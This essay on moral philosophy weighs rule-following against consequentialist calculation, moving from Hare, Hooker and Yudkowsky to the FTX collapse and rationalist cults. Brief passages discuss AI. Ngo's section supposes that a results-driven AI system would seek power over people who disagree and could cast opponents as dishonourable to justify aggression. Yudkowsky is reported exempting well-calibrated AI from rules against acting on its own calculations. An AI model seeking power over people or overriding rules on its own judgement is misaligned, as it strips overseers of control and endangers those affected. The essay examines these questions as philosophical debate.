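In *Moral Conflicts*, the philosopher R. M. Hare (1978) divided moral thinking into two levels. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles they learned growing up. At the critical level, they work out what would be best for everyone affected. Hare imagined an "archangel" with unlimited knowledge and no human weaknesses, who would need only critical thinking, and a "prole" who could not think critically at all and had to get his principles from others. He thought everyone resembles both to some degree.

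In Hare's main example, he has promised his children a picnic on the river when an old friend arrives from Australia who has only one afternoon to see Oxford. Two principles conflict, so he has to think critically. He describes the situation without naming anyone, then looks for a judgement he could accept in every situation like it, including imaginary ones in which he is one of the children or the friend. Only a judgement that is best for all of them together passes this test, so he reaches the same answer as an act-utilitarian.

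If the man shows his friend the colleges instead of going on the picnic, he will still feel bad, and Hare thinks he should. In another example, he smuggles a woman out of East Berlin in his luggage and feels guilty about lying to the guards, though he is sure he ought to lie. He would be a worse man if he felt nothing. Hare disliked calling principles like the one against lying "rules of thumb", because an engineer who departs from a rule of thumb feels no guilt. He gave a similar answer to Williams's story about Jim, who can save nineteen villagers by shooting one. Decent people would hate to do this, and utilitarians have good reason to raise people to feel that way.

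Hare wanted people to rely on principles partly because people "cook" their calculations, for example by persuading themselves that a convenient lie will do little harm. He also thought a few bad results were a poor reason to reject a principle. If seat belts reduce the risk of injury in 95 per cent of severe collisions and increase it in 5 per cent, it makes sense to wear one every time.

This arrangement preserves much of what the three practices protect. Maya can visit Tom out of affection, and Abe would be ashamed to let Dora down. The difficulty is knowing when a case is hard enough to calculate. Hare said this was not a philosophical question, because it depends on how far each person can trust her own thinking. McDonough (1992), in *Moral Rules, Utilitarianism and Schizophrenic Moral Education*, objects that everyday rules conflict much more often than Hare supposed, so people would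 have to think critically very often. Maya's friendship conflicts with her work most weeks, so she could soon be using her table again. Abe might also see a conflict in Bert and Carl's promises, and Dora can't tell in advance whether he will.

The two levels can also conflict. If Abe keeps his word when breaking it would have done more good, he has followed the best method and still done the wrong thing. The philosopher Brad Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, thinks it can be problematic to recommend rules for making decisions while denying that they help determine what is right. Hare could answer that a doctor who uses the best available test will sometimes treat a healthy patient by mistake, and that nobody should blame the doctor for it.

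### Deciding only the rules

Hooker closes the gap by letting rules determine what is right. Under Hooker's formula, which Tobia quotes in *Rule-Consequentialism's Assumptions*, an act is wrong if and only if the best code of rules forbids it. The best code is the one that would have the highest expected value if nearly everyone in each new generation internalized it. If that code requires people to keep promises like Abe's, Abe acts rightly in keeping his, even if breaking it would have done slightly more good.

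The value of a moral code depends partly on the burden of teaching it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a simple code would be worth n once people had accepted it, and a more demanding code would be worth n + 5. Getting people to accept the codes subtracts 1 and 7 from these values, so the simple code is better, at n − 1 rather than n − 2. Rule-consequentialists should count only the burden of teaching children who have no moral views yet. If they also counted the burden of persuading adults, a sexist society's attachment to its rules would be a reason to keep those rules.

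Hooker's code is for people everywhere, so it is unlikely to mention three months of mourning, but it might include a more general rule about honouring the dead as one's community does. When two codes have equal expected value, the encyclopedia recommends the one closer to conventional morality, because social changes often have unexpected consequences, which usually seem bad.

In *Inconsistency and the Theoretical Commitments of Hooker's Rule-Consequentialism*, Card (2007) presses the standard objection, a dilemma, against Hooker. Whenever keeping a promise would do less good than breaking it, a rule-consequentialist seems to have a reason to add an exception to the rule. If she adds every such exception, the code becomes "do whatever does the most good", and her theory collapses into act-consequentialism. She can reply that people would struggle to learn so many exceptions and would misapply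 them, and that Dora couldn't rely on anyone who had learned them.

That answer deals with the collapse, but it means following the rules will sometimes do less good than breaking them, even when everyone can see this. J. J. C. Smart called obeying a rule then "rule worship". *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism* quotes a similar complaint by Wiland, who finds it "rather arbitrary" to choose rules for the good they do and then refuse to judge acts the same way. *Objections to Rule Consequentialism* (2022) points out that many people like the theory because reliable rules are a better guide than calculation. This is a good reason to follow rules, but it doesn't show that rules make acts right or wrong.

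Hooker makes the theory less rigid by including a rule to prevent disasters, so Abe could break his promise in order to take an injured neighbour to hospital. He also denies that a rule-consequentialist must start from the aim of doing as much good as possible. She might hold the theory because it best fits her considered moral convictions. *Rule-consequentialism's essence and rationale* discusses this argument among others. It avoids the charge of incoherence but reduces the model's authority. If she accepts the theory because it agrees with her about promises, she is using her convictions to test the model as much as she is using it to test her rules.

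### Keeping the theory out of sight

People might not do the most good if they all accepted act-consequentialism. *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* explains that the result depends partly on whether people who accept a theory try to use it when making decisions. If they do, they may calculate badly and achieve less. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit called a theory self-effacing if it would require everyone to come to believe a different theory. He did not think that being self-effacing would make a theory false.

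Self-effacing consequentialism could leave the practices of loyalty, rights and ritual as they are, because nobody taking part in them would think about the theory. But if nobody believes the theory, nobody can use it to notice that a custom like footbinding should end. If a few people believe it, they may have to manage what everyone else believes.

Sidgwick accepted something like this. He thought it might be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to recommend openly, and that this opinion should also stay fairly secret. Williams called such views "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors, because an elite would know the real reason for the rules while the people living under them would not. If someone taught Dora that promises were binding, and did so only because her believing it was useful, she might reasonably object when she found out.

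Hare put both roles inside one person. Williams thought this created a different problem, because a loyalty like Maya's affects how she sees Tom even when she is reflecting, so she can't easily set it aside and assess how useful it is. Railton's Juan avoids the secrecy, since he can tell Linda what he believes, but he too has to combine the two points of view.

### Rules for unreliable minds

In October 2008, Yudkowsky gave a rationalist version of the argument for rules in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*. He thinks people evolved to believe sincerely that they want power for the good of their group, then to use it for themselves once they have it. If so, a person's belief that everyone would benefit from her taking power is weak evidence that they would. He compares this to running on corrupted hardware. He proposes a rule against cheating to gain power, even when cheating seems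 best for the group, and describes this as consequentialist reasoning "at one meta-level up".

The rule applies only to minds with this flaw. Yudkowsky wouldn't apply it to a society of AI systems that made well-calibrated estimates, and he wouldn't be alarmed if a well-designed AI system judged it right to sacrifice one person to save five. Creatures that overestimated the harm they did to others would need the opposite rule. Otherwise they would refuse to breathe because it uses oxygen that others could have. A commenter observed that Hare had already discussed this, with angels as the example instead of AI systems.

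Six days later, in *Ethical Injunctions*, Yudkowsky discussed rules against doing certain things even when doing them seems right. His reasons included bias and the fact that some kinds of act occasionally lead to disasters that nobody included in the calculation. Someone might comfort herself with a false belief for years, then find a lump and pray instead of seeing a doctor, a mistake that could outweigh all the comfort.

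One of Yudkowsky's examples of an injunction is never to murder an innocent person who has helped you. But he also describes Norwegian saboteurs who boarded a ferry carrying heavy water for the German nuclear programme. A watchman found them and let them stay because they said they were escaping the Gestapo. The saboteurs sank the ferry without warning him, and eighteen people died. Yudkowsky can't bring himself to condemn them, and he isn't sure that any injunction should hold in every situation.

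Redoing the calculation with an allowance for bias may not help, because the allowance could be biased too. As Yudkowsky asks, "Who says that meta-reasoning is immune from corruption?" He adds that when people think they have become smarter than their ethics, they always argue for less strictness. If they were only correcting mistakes, some of them should have concluded that their old rules were too lax. This is his impression and not a survey, but Abe could usefully ask himself whether he has ever recalculated and decided that he owed Dora more than he thought.

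### Rules as approximations

Jan Kulveit treats deontology and virtue ethics as approximations to consequentialism for people who can't foresee much. Physicists often simulate molecules with Newton's laws, although quantum mechanics is more accurate, because the full quantum calculation would take too long. Similarly, it is much easier to learn what usually happens when people lie than to predict the results of a particular lie. If a clever calculation favours breaking a sensible rule, Kulveit thinks the calculation is probably wrong.

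He values virtues for a different reason. People leave most of their important decisions to their future selves, so the most important effect of an act may be how it changes the person who does it. If Maya skips a visit, Tom loses one evening's company, but she may also become more likely to skip later visits.

Kulveit's comparison has a weakness. Physicists can test Newton's laws against measurements to find where they fail, but nobody can work out all the consequences of keeping promises, so nobody can say how good an approximation the rule of keeping them is. Kulveit accepts that ethics has no established theory of when to use each approximation, and thinks people have to rely on judgement.

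### Making other people predictable

Anna Salamon, who co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, gives another reason for rules in *Ethical Design Patterns* (2025). She argues that people who try to improve society by direct calculation often achieve the opposite of what they intended, because so many other people react. Programmers have a similar problem when any part of a large program can affect any other, so they use design patterns, which are well-tried ways of organising code that keep it understandable. Salamon thinks ethical rules keep human affairs understandable in the same way. Because people respect property, someone who buys tea can count on having it without predicting what others will do. Similarly, a promise saves Dora from predicting Abe's calculations.

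Salamon also credits ethical patterns with some social changes. Mothers Against Drunk Driving, an American campaign group, popularised phrases such as "designated driver" and made it easier to ask a drunk friend for his keys. In 1840s Vienna, by contrast, doctors rejected Ignaz Semmelweis's evidence that they could save women in childbirth by washing their hands. Salamon suspects people had no good way to face the thought that respected doctors had been killing their patients, though she acknowledges people also lacked the germ theory of disease.

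Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to LessWrong, objected that these cases don't show that ethics made the difference. The consensus against drunk driving formed only after accident statistics made the danger undeniable. Cigarettes, leaded petrol and ozone-destroying chemicals also did enormous visible damage before people agreed to act. He blamed the delays on unclear evidence, differences of opinion, and industries whose profits go to a few while the harm is spread over many. A commenter replied that people could have acted sooner if they had already had a suitable rule, but that is a guess. Salamon's point about tea still holds, because it concerns what people can rely on once a rule is in place, not how societies come to adopt one.

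### Which lines not to cross

Someone who accepts fixed prohibitions for these reasons still has to decide which prohibitions to accept. Scott Alexander tries to find a general test in *What Deontological Bars?* (2026), prompted by a dispute among people worried about AI. Some want to help the least irresponsible AI companies, others campaign for a pause, and each side is a little nervous that the other is crossing a moral line.

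| Proposed test | What it gets right | Where it runs into trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Act as if everyone would follow your rule | It forbids assassinating elected leaders | Ukraine would have to abolish its army |
| Don't be the first to break a norm that works | Ukraine may keep its army | A blogger may mislead readers for a good cause, because many others already do |
| Don't do what would be bad if everyone did it, unless the norm has failed and keeping it means losing to people who break it | Ukraine keeps its army and the blogger must be honest | Nobody can say how much the blogger must be losing before he may lie |

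Alexander also considers someone who is offered a job as a concentration camp guard and could get away with being 90 per cent as brutal as the other guards. Taking the job would have better results than leaving it to someone else, and an exception for broken norms would seem to permit it. Alexander thinks that to refuse, a person has to act as if everyone would follow her rule, which brings back the problem of Ukraine's army. He tentatively concludes that neither side of the AI dispute is crossing a line.

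Alexander's last test gives the usual answer in Abe's case. Bert and Carl are about to break their promises, but they aren't taking advantage of Abe, so he has no excuse to break his. But Alexander judges each test by whether it agrees with verdicts he already trusts, such as refusing the guard's job, and he is surer of those verdicts than of any rule that might explain them.

### Should norms have to earn their place?

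Some consequentialists on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, argue that a norm deserves support only if it has good results. In their view, consequentialists can explain why to keep a norm that makes people's lives better overall, and everyone has reason to replace one that makes them worse. They ask why anyone would care more about an abstract rule than about the people it affects.

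One argument for this view starts with an imagined newspaper report that someone could have pushed one person in front of a trolley to save five. Before learning what happened, a reader should presumably hope that one person died rather than five. If so, the reader has a reason to want people to follow norms that permit pushing, as long as this causes no worse harm later.

A defender of rights can share the hope without accepting the conclusion. People may be glad that a jury acquitted a guilty but harmless man and still think jurors should follow the evidence. Consequentialists can reply that jurors should follow the evidence because doing so has good results. But even if a norm has good results, it doesn't follow that those results are the only reason to respect it. For example, the practice of promising benefits nearly everyone, but Abe owes the van to Dora in particular.

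### Character instead of goals

In *Aligning to Virtues* (2026), AI safety researcher Richard Ngo proposes giving AI systems virtues. He thinks an AI system designed to pursue certain results has an incentive to gain power over people who disagree. He considers fixed rules safer but too rigid, and thinks an obedient system will help a user harm others. Ngo would prefer systems with integrity, honour, kindness and dutifulness, the qualities he wants in politicians. A system that only follows a rule against lying might still mislead people, whereas an honest one would try to make sure they understood.

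Critics replied that people agree more on the names of virtues than on how to apply them. One asked to whom a dutiful system would owe its duty. Another warned that a system could call its opponents dishonourable and then treat aggression as justice. A third asked whether people would choose the virtues by their consequences, which would bring consequentialism back. Ngo expects a mixture of methods, including reasoning about consequences, relying on the traditions that produced existing virtues, and letting people try different virtues.

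A commenter who favoured consequentialism thought the head of the agency responsible for air safety should be chosen for preventing plane crashes, not for being admirable. Somebody answered that a pure calculator told to prevent crashes would destroy all the planes. The reply was that this was a strawman of consequentialism. A designer could avoid this result by giving weight to travel as well as safety, but the exchange shows how much depends on what designers remember to include.

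Ngo admits that virtues make it harder to check whether training has worked, because they leave more to a system's judgement. People have the same difficulty judging one another. Tom would rather have a kind friend than one who follows a rule about visiting, but Dora can more easily tell whether Abe has kept a promise than whether he is honourable.

### When breaking the rule looks better

If Abe follows a rule only because of its results, he seems to have no reason to follow it when breaking it would do more good. But he has to decide by what looks better to him. Suppose he is tempted to break 100 promises over his life. Breaking 20 of them would do 2 units of good each, and breaking the other 80 would do 3 units of harm each. He recognises all 20 good cases, but because he wants to break the promises, he also mistakes 20 of the harmful cases for good ones.

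If Abe breaks all 40 promises that look worth breaking, he does 40 units of good and 60 of harm. He would do better to keep them all, even though he knows that half of them really are worth breaking. Following the rule can therefore be the better choice even when breaking it looks better, as long as he can't tell his good judgements from his bad ones. If he made only 13 mistakes, he would do 39 units of harm, and breaking promises would do slightly more good than harm. Someone who thinks her judgement is better than average will be tempted to assume she makes that few mistakes, and Abe's estimate of his own mistakes may be as biased as his estimate of Dora's loss.

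Phoning Dora would be a better check than another calculation. He can explain about Bert and Carl and ask her to release him from his promise. She knows what she would lose, and she has no wish to find an excuse for him. If she says no, he learns something about the harm of breaking the promise, but on the ordinary understanding of promising he is also still bound by it, even if he thinks she has misjudged that harm.

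A son who made a secret promise to his dying father has nobody to contact about breaking it. Suppose he is right that breaking it would do a little more good. If he was well brought up, he may still feel guilty, and Hare would approve. He can regard the guilt as a false alarm if he thinks promises matter only for their results, but if he thinks he owes it to his father to keep the promise, the guilt is justified.

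## What happened when people reasoned by the model

Sam Bankman-Fried ran FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that was once the second largest in the world. He was a utilitarian, and he said he was getting rich in order to give most of the money away. He could have asked his customers before he spent their money, as Abe can ask Dora to release him from his promise, but he told them it was safe. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, many people took it as a test of living by expected value.

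### A bet on the whole Earth

Ten months before FTX collapsed, the economist Tyler Cowen questioned Sam Bankman-Fried about his ethics in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)*. Bankman-Fried agreed that he was a fairly pure follower of Bentham. He described consequentialism as an outlook where "you turn things into numbers, and you decide which number is the biggest". He also felt very strongly that a Benthamite should be risk-neutral about social welfare, valuing a gamble at exactly its average result.

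Cowen then offered Bankman-Fried a game with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 per cent chance of losing everything. Bankman-Fried wanted to assume that the two Earths could not affect each other, because otherwise people might have settled the second one anyway. He raised no other serious objection, and he didn't disagree when Cowen said he would have to keep playing, double or nothing.

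If the Earth today counts as 1, each round multiplies the expected value by (0.51 × 2) + (0.49 × 0) = 1.02.

| Rounds played | Chance that anything is left | Earths if it is | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 20 | 0.00014% | 1,048,576 | 1.49 |

After ten rounds the expected value is 1.22 times what it was at the start, but the chance that anyone is alive is about one in 840. Cowen asked whether this would gamble the world out of existence. Bankman-Fried answered that it might lead instead to "an enormously valuable existence". That could happen only if he stopped, but each extra round raises the expected value, so he would never have a reason to stop, and if he played for ever he would be certain to lose everything.

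Decision theory doesn't require anyone to accept this bet. A person may value two Earths at less than twice as much as one, and the first round is worth playing only if they value two at more than 1/0.51, or about 1.96, times as much. Someone who thought a second Earth would add 90 per cent as much value as the first should refuse, because 0.51 × 1.9 is about 0.97, which is less than the value of 1 they already have. Bankman-Fried's answer depended on his view that welfare adds up without limit.

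He seems to have taken a similar attitude to money. Caroline Ellison, his former girlfriend, ran Alameda Research, the trading firm he owned. She testified that he was willing to lose $10 million on a coin flip if he could win slightly more, and that he ran his businesses the same way (Michigan Public, 2023). According to Philanthropy Daily, she also testified that he often discussed a coin flip that would either make the world twice as good or destroy it.

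Donors can reasonably argue for taking more financial risks with their own money than other people do. A second $10 million adds little to a rich person's comfort, but it may buy nearly as many malaria nets as the first. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Bankman-Fried said he expected people who wanted to help the world to be over-represented among the most successful "and maybe least successful". The argument does not cover risks taken with other people's money. FTX's customers stood to lose their deposits if his bets failed, and he had not offered them a share of the winnings.

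### What the courts decided

A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison the following year. Kaplan put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders (Neumeister, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*). A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2026, finding that Bankman-Fried had spent customers' money on property, political contributions and investments while assuring them it was safe.

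Bankman-Fried's lawyers argued on appeal that the jury should have heard evidence that his investments were sound and that people would eventually get their money back. The judges replied that the fraud was complete once he moved the money to Alameda, "regardless of how strongly he believed he might later return the money" (ABC News, *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court*, 2026). Dora could similarly tell Abe that if he takes back the van on Saturday morning, he has broken his promise, even if he sincerely expects to make it up to her later.

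### Too much calculation or too little

Some people concluded that Bankman-Fried had never cared about ethics. Shortly after the collapse, the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper asked him by direct message whether the "ethics stuff" had been mostly a front. According to Futurism, he answered "Yeah" and added that this wasn't all of it but was "a lot". Readers on the EA Forum pointed out that the two had been discussing whether there are things one must not do even for a good cause. He may have meant that he only pretended to accept such limits, in which case he could still have been sincere about doing good. His word can't settle the matter, because Kaplan found that he had repeatedly lied under oath.

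Caroline Ellison's testimony suggests that Sam Bankman-Fried rejected rules against lying and stealing. *Caroline Ellison’s latest testimony included utilitarianism, Saudi money, Thai prostitutes* (Weiss, 2023) reports her telling the jury that he thought only maximizing utility mattered, and that such rules didn't fit into that. InsuranceNewsNet's *Sam Bankman-Fried thought he was above basic ethics like ‘don’t lie’* reports her saying that he thought utilitarian arguments for the rules didn't work, and that his view made her more willing to lie and steal over time. She had pleaded guilty and was testifying for the prosecution, so she had a motive to blame his influence.

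Yet he knew from his own life why a rule can work better than calculation. He told Cowen that he had once tried to give up meat by deciding at each meal. For six months he would stand in the cafeteria, think about vegetarian food for four minutes, and then get a steak and cheese sandwich. He succeeded only when he ruled out meat altogether. He didn't object to eating animals that had lived happily, but he kept the rule because he didn't want to investigate every dinner. He apparently saw no need for a rule about customers' deposits, where the temptation was much greater.

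A consequentialist can also argue that the fraud was a miscalculation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that using the deposits had a 90 per cent chance of earning $1 billion for charity and a 10 per cent chance of losing $8 billion of customers' money. The expected gain is 0.9 − 0.8 = $0.1 billion. If the loss also exposed the fraud and cost charities $5 billion in future donations, the expected result is 0.9 − 1.3 = −$0.4 billion. According to 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, Bankman-Fried had promised more money to effective altruist projects than anyone else. The charity had held him up as an example, and withdrew its endorsement within days of the collapse.

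Leading effective altruists mostly said Bankman-Fried had ignored their advice. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the movement and had encouraged him to earn money in order to give it away, wrote that week that effective altruists had long stressed honesty and common-sense moral constraints. If Bankman-Fried had misused customers' funds, he wrote, he must have thought he was above such considerations. But two months earlier, in *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had argued that anyone who maximizes one thing risks damaging others whose importance they haven't noticed. He concluded that effective altruists need moderation from outside their core idea.

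Karnofsky's view seems better supported, because a decision procedure has to work for people who are ambitious, hurried and inclined to believe what suits them. A perfect consequentialist might well have left the deposits alone, but that is little help in deciding whether people should use the model. If we attribute every disaster to miscalculation, we can't treat any disaster as evidence against using it.

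### A diagnosis from virtue ethics

Soon after the collapse, a writer on the EA Forum argued that the messages to Piper should not surprise virtue ethicists, who judge acts by the character they come from. The writer admitted to being an amateur guessing at a stranger's mind, but was more confident about rationalists and effective altruists in general.

The argument starts from Stocker's split between reasons and motives. Someone who analyses every moral choice gets used to holding back her first response until she has finished thinking. Comparing options for too long also weakens her attachment to the one she picks, much as friends can discuss where to eat until nobody looks forward to the meal. If this keeps happening with moral choices, right and wrong may come to feel like an optimization problem, and then like a game. The writer thought John Stuart Mill had suffered from this coldness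 and that reading a memoir had helped him recover. The writer guessed that the coldness affected 5 to 20 per cent of people in the two communities.

Several readers described the opposite experience. One said that without effective altruism he would hardly give malaria a thought. He also said he was cold by nature, and that when a friend was unhappy he made himself warmer by remembering what the friendship meant. Another said that if he had followed his heart he would be unemployed, playing video games and crying over a former girlfriend. A third, borrowing terms from *Limits to Legibility*, thought people need both intuition and explicit reasoning, because intuition holds values that explicit reasoning can't, but has biases that people can often predict by reasoning.

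The writer replied that reasoning can help people to care, but that it is better to reach the point of caring without it. The writer also thought governments and charities should use consequentialist reasoning to set policy. The writer predicted that the most involved members of the communities would show more of a maximizer's mindset and less warmth towards what they chose, and agreed with a critic that this needed data. A survey confirming the prediction would not show that the communities make people colder, because cold people might be more likely to join.

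This diagnosis fits Maya's visits to Tom better than it fits FTX. Tom wants Maya to care about him, but FTX's customers needed Bankman-Fried to leave their deposits alone, whether or not he cared about them.

### Small groups that went wrong

FTX was one company with an unusual founder. Ozy Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025) covers a wider range of cases. It draws on conversations with ten people associated with troubled groups on the edge of the rationalist community, and with others who remembered the community's early years. Brennan is a rationalist and knew several of them, which brought unusual frankness but also some risk of bias.

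The best-known group is the Zizians, whom Brennan describes as vegan anarchists linked to six violent deaths. Another, Leverage Research, began with a theory of psychology, and some of its researchers ended up fighting one another with occult rituals. A third, Black Lotus, was a Burning Man camp led by Brent Dill.

Academics who study such groups often treat beliefs as an excuse for leaders' use of threats and isolation. Most of Brennan's interviewees disagreed, and said the beliefs caused most of the damage. The Zizians held an obscure version of decision theory under which people should always escalate when threatened, and they had argued for it seriously for years before anyone died. Rationalists admire people who follow an idea to its conclusion and are willing to break conventions to act on it. Brennan thinks this combination is dangerous because many people have already lived conventionally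 and seen the results, but nobody has tested the alternative.

Several interviewees singled out consequentialism as a risky idea to take seriously. Dill convinced some followers that he was a genius who would achieve extraordinary things once he stopped being depressed, so no sacrifice for his recovery seemed too large to them. Suppose a follower believes there is a 1 per cent chance that helping him will produce a benefit of 1 million, on a scale where a year of her own happiness is worth 100. She correctly calculates that helping has an expected value of 10,000, equal to a century of her happiness, but she got both the 1 per cent and the 1 million from Dill.

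Isolation made such numbers harder to check. When a follower objected, Dill would consult several others and send one who agreed with him to talk to the objector. Leverage housed its researchers, fed them and handled their mail, and many lost touch with anyone outside. Groups did better when their work could visibly fail. The Leverage team that worked on a cryptocurrency stayed fairly normal, while the teams that spent ten hours at a time examining one another's minds did not.

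Brennan advises people to trust an argument less the longer and more abstract it is, especially if it concludes that hurting someone is acceptable. If an argument has ten steps, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of being right, the whole argument has only a 35 per cent chance of being right. Brennan also suggests that rationalists should talk more about the ethical injunctions that Yudkowsky proposed in 2008.

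These cases are weaker evidence against the model than they first appear. Dill's followers were weighing costs against benefits, but a belief in demons has little to do with consequentialism, and a policy of always escalating sounds more like a fixed rule than a calculation. Many members were also poor, ill or cut off from their families, and had nowhere else to go. Brennan calls the community as a whole remarkably functional, and one interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, only more interesting to read about. We can't tell whether that is true from half a dozen bad groups without a count of bad groups elsewhere.

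### The good that calculation has done

The same sense of enormous stakes helped some people. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he moved into Benton House, an early rationalist group house. He got himself out of bed by thinking that the whole future depended on his learning to program. He now works as a programmer and donates to global health and AI safety charities.

Effective altruists have also given on a large scale. In *In Continued Defense of Effective Altruism* (2023), Scott Alexander estimated that the movement had saved about 200,000 lives, mostly by preventing malaria. Nobody can identify the people who would otherwise have died, so the total relies on estimates of how many deaths each donation prevents. But good trials support those estimates. In *Insecticide-treated nets for preventing malaria*, Pryce, Richardson and Lengeler (2018) combined several trials and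 found that nets cut child deaths by about 17 per cent, preventing 5.6 deaths a year for every thousand children protected.

It would be a mistake to weigh these lives against the $11 billion that FTX lost, because the model was used for different sorts of decisions. Most of the donors who paid for nets had nothing to do with Bankman-Fried. They were choosing where to send their own money, usually with no prior obligation to any of the charities, and they could draw on evidence from trials. Bankman-Fried was deciding whether to meet his obligations to people who had trusted him, and evidence of his mistake came too late.

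Alexander has also argued that utilitarians may be less willing than other people to break a principle for the greater good. He listed several things he opposes but many non-utilitarians accept, such as compulsory schooling. Commenters objected that people can oppose compulsory schooling for reasons unrelated to utilitarianism, and can support it without thinking they are breaking a principle. One self-described utilitarian expected many utilitarians to face at least one serious situation in which their theory required them to lie, cheat or betray someone. A better test would be to find out what they did in such situations, and whether the people they dealt with had agreed to take the risk.
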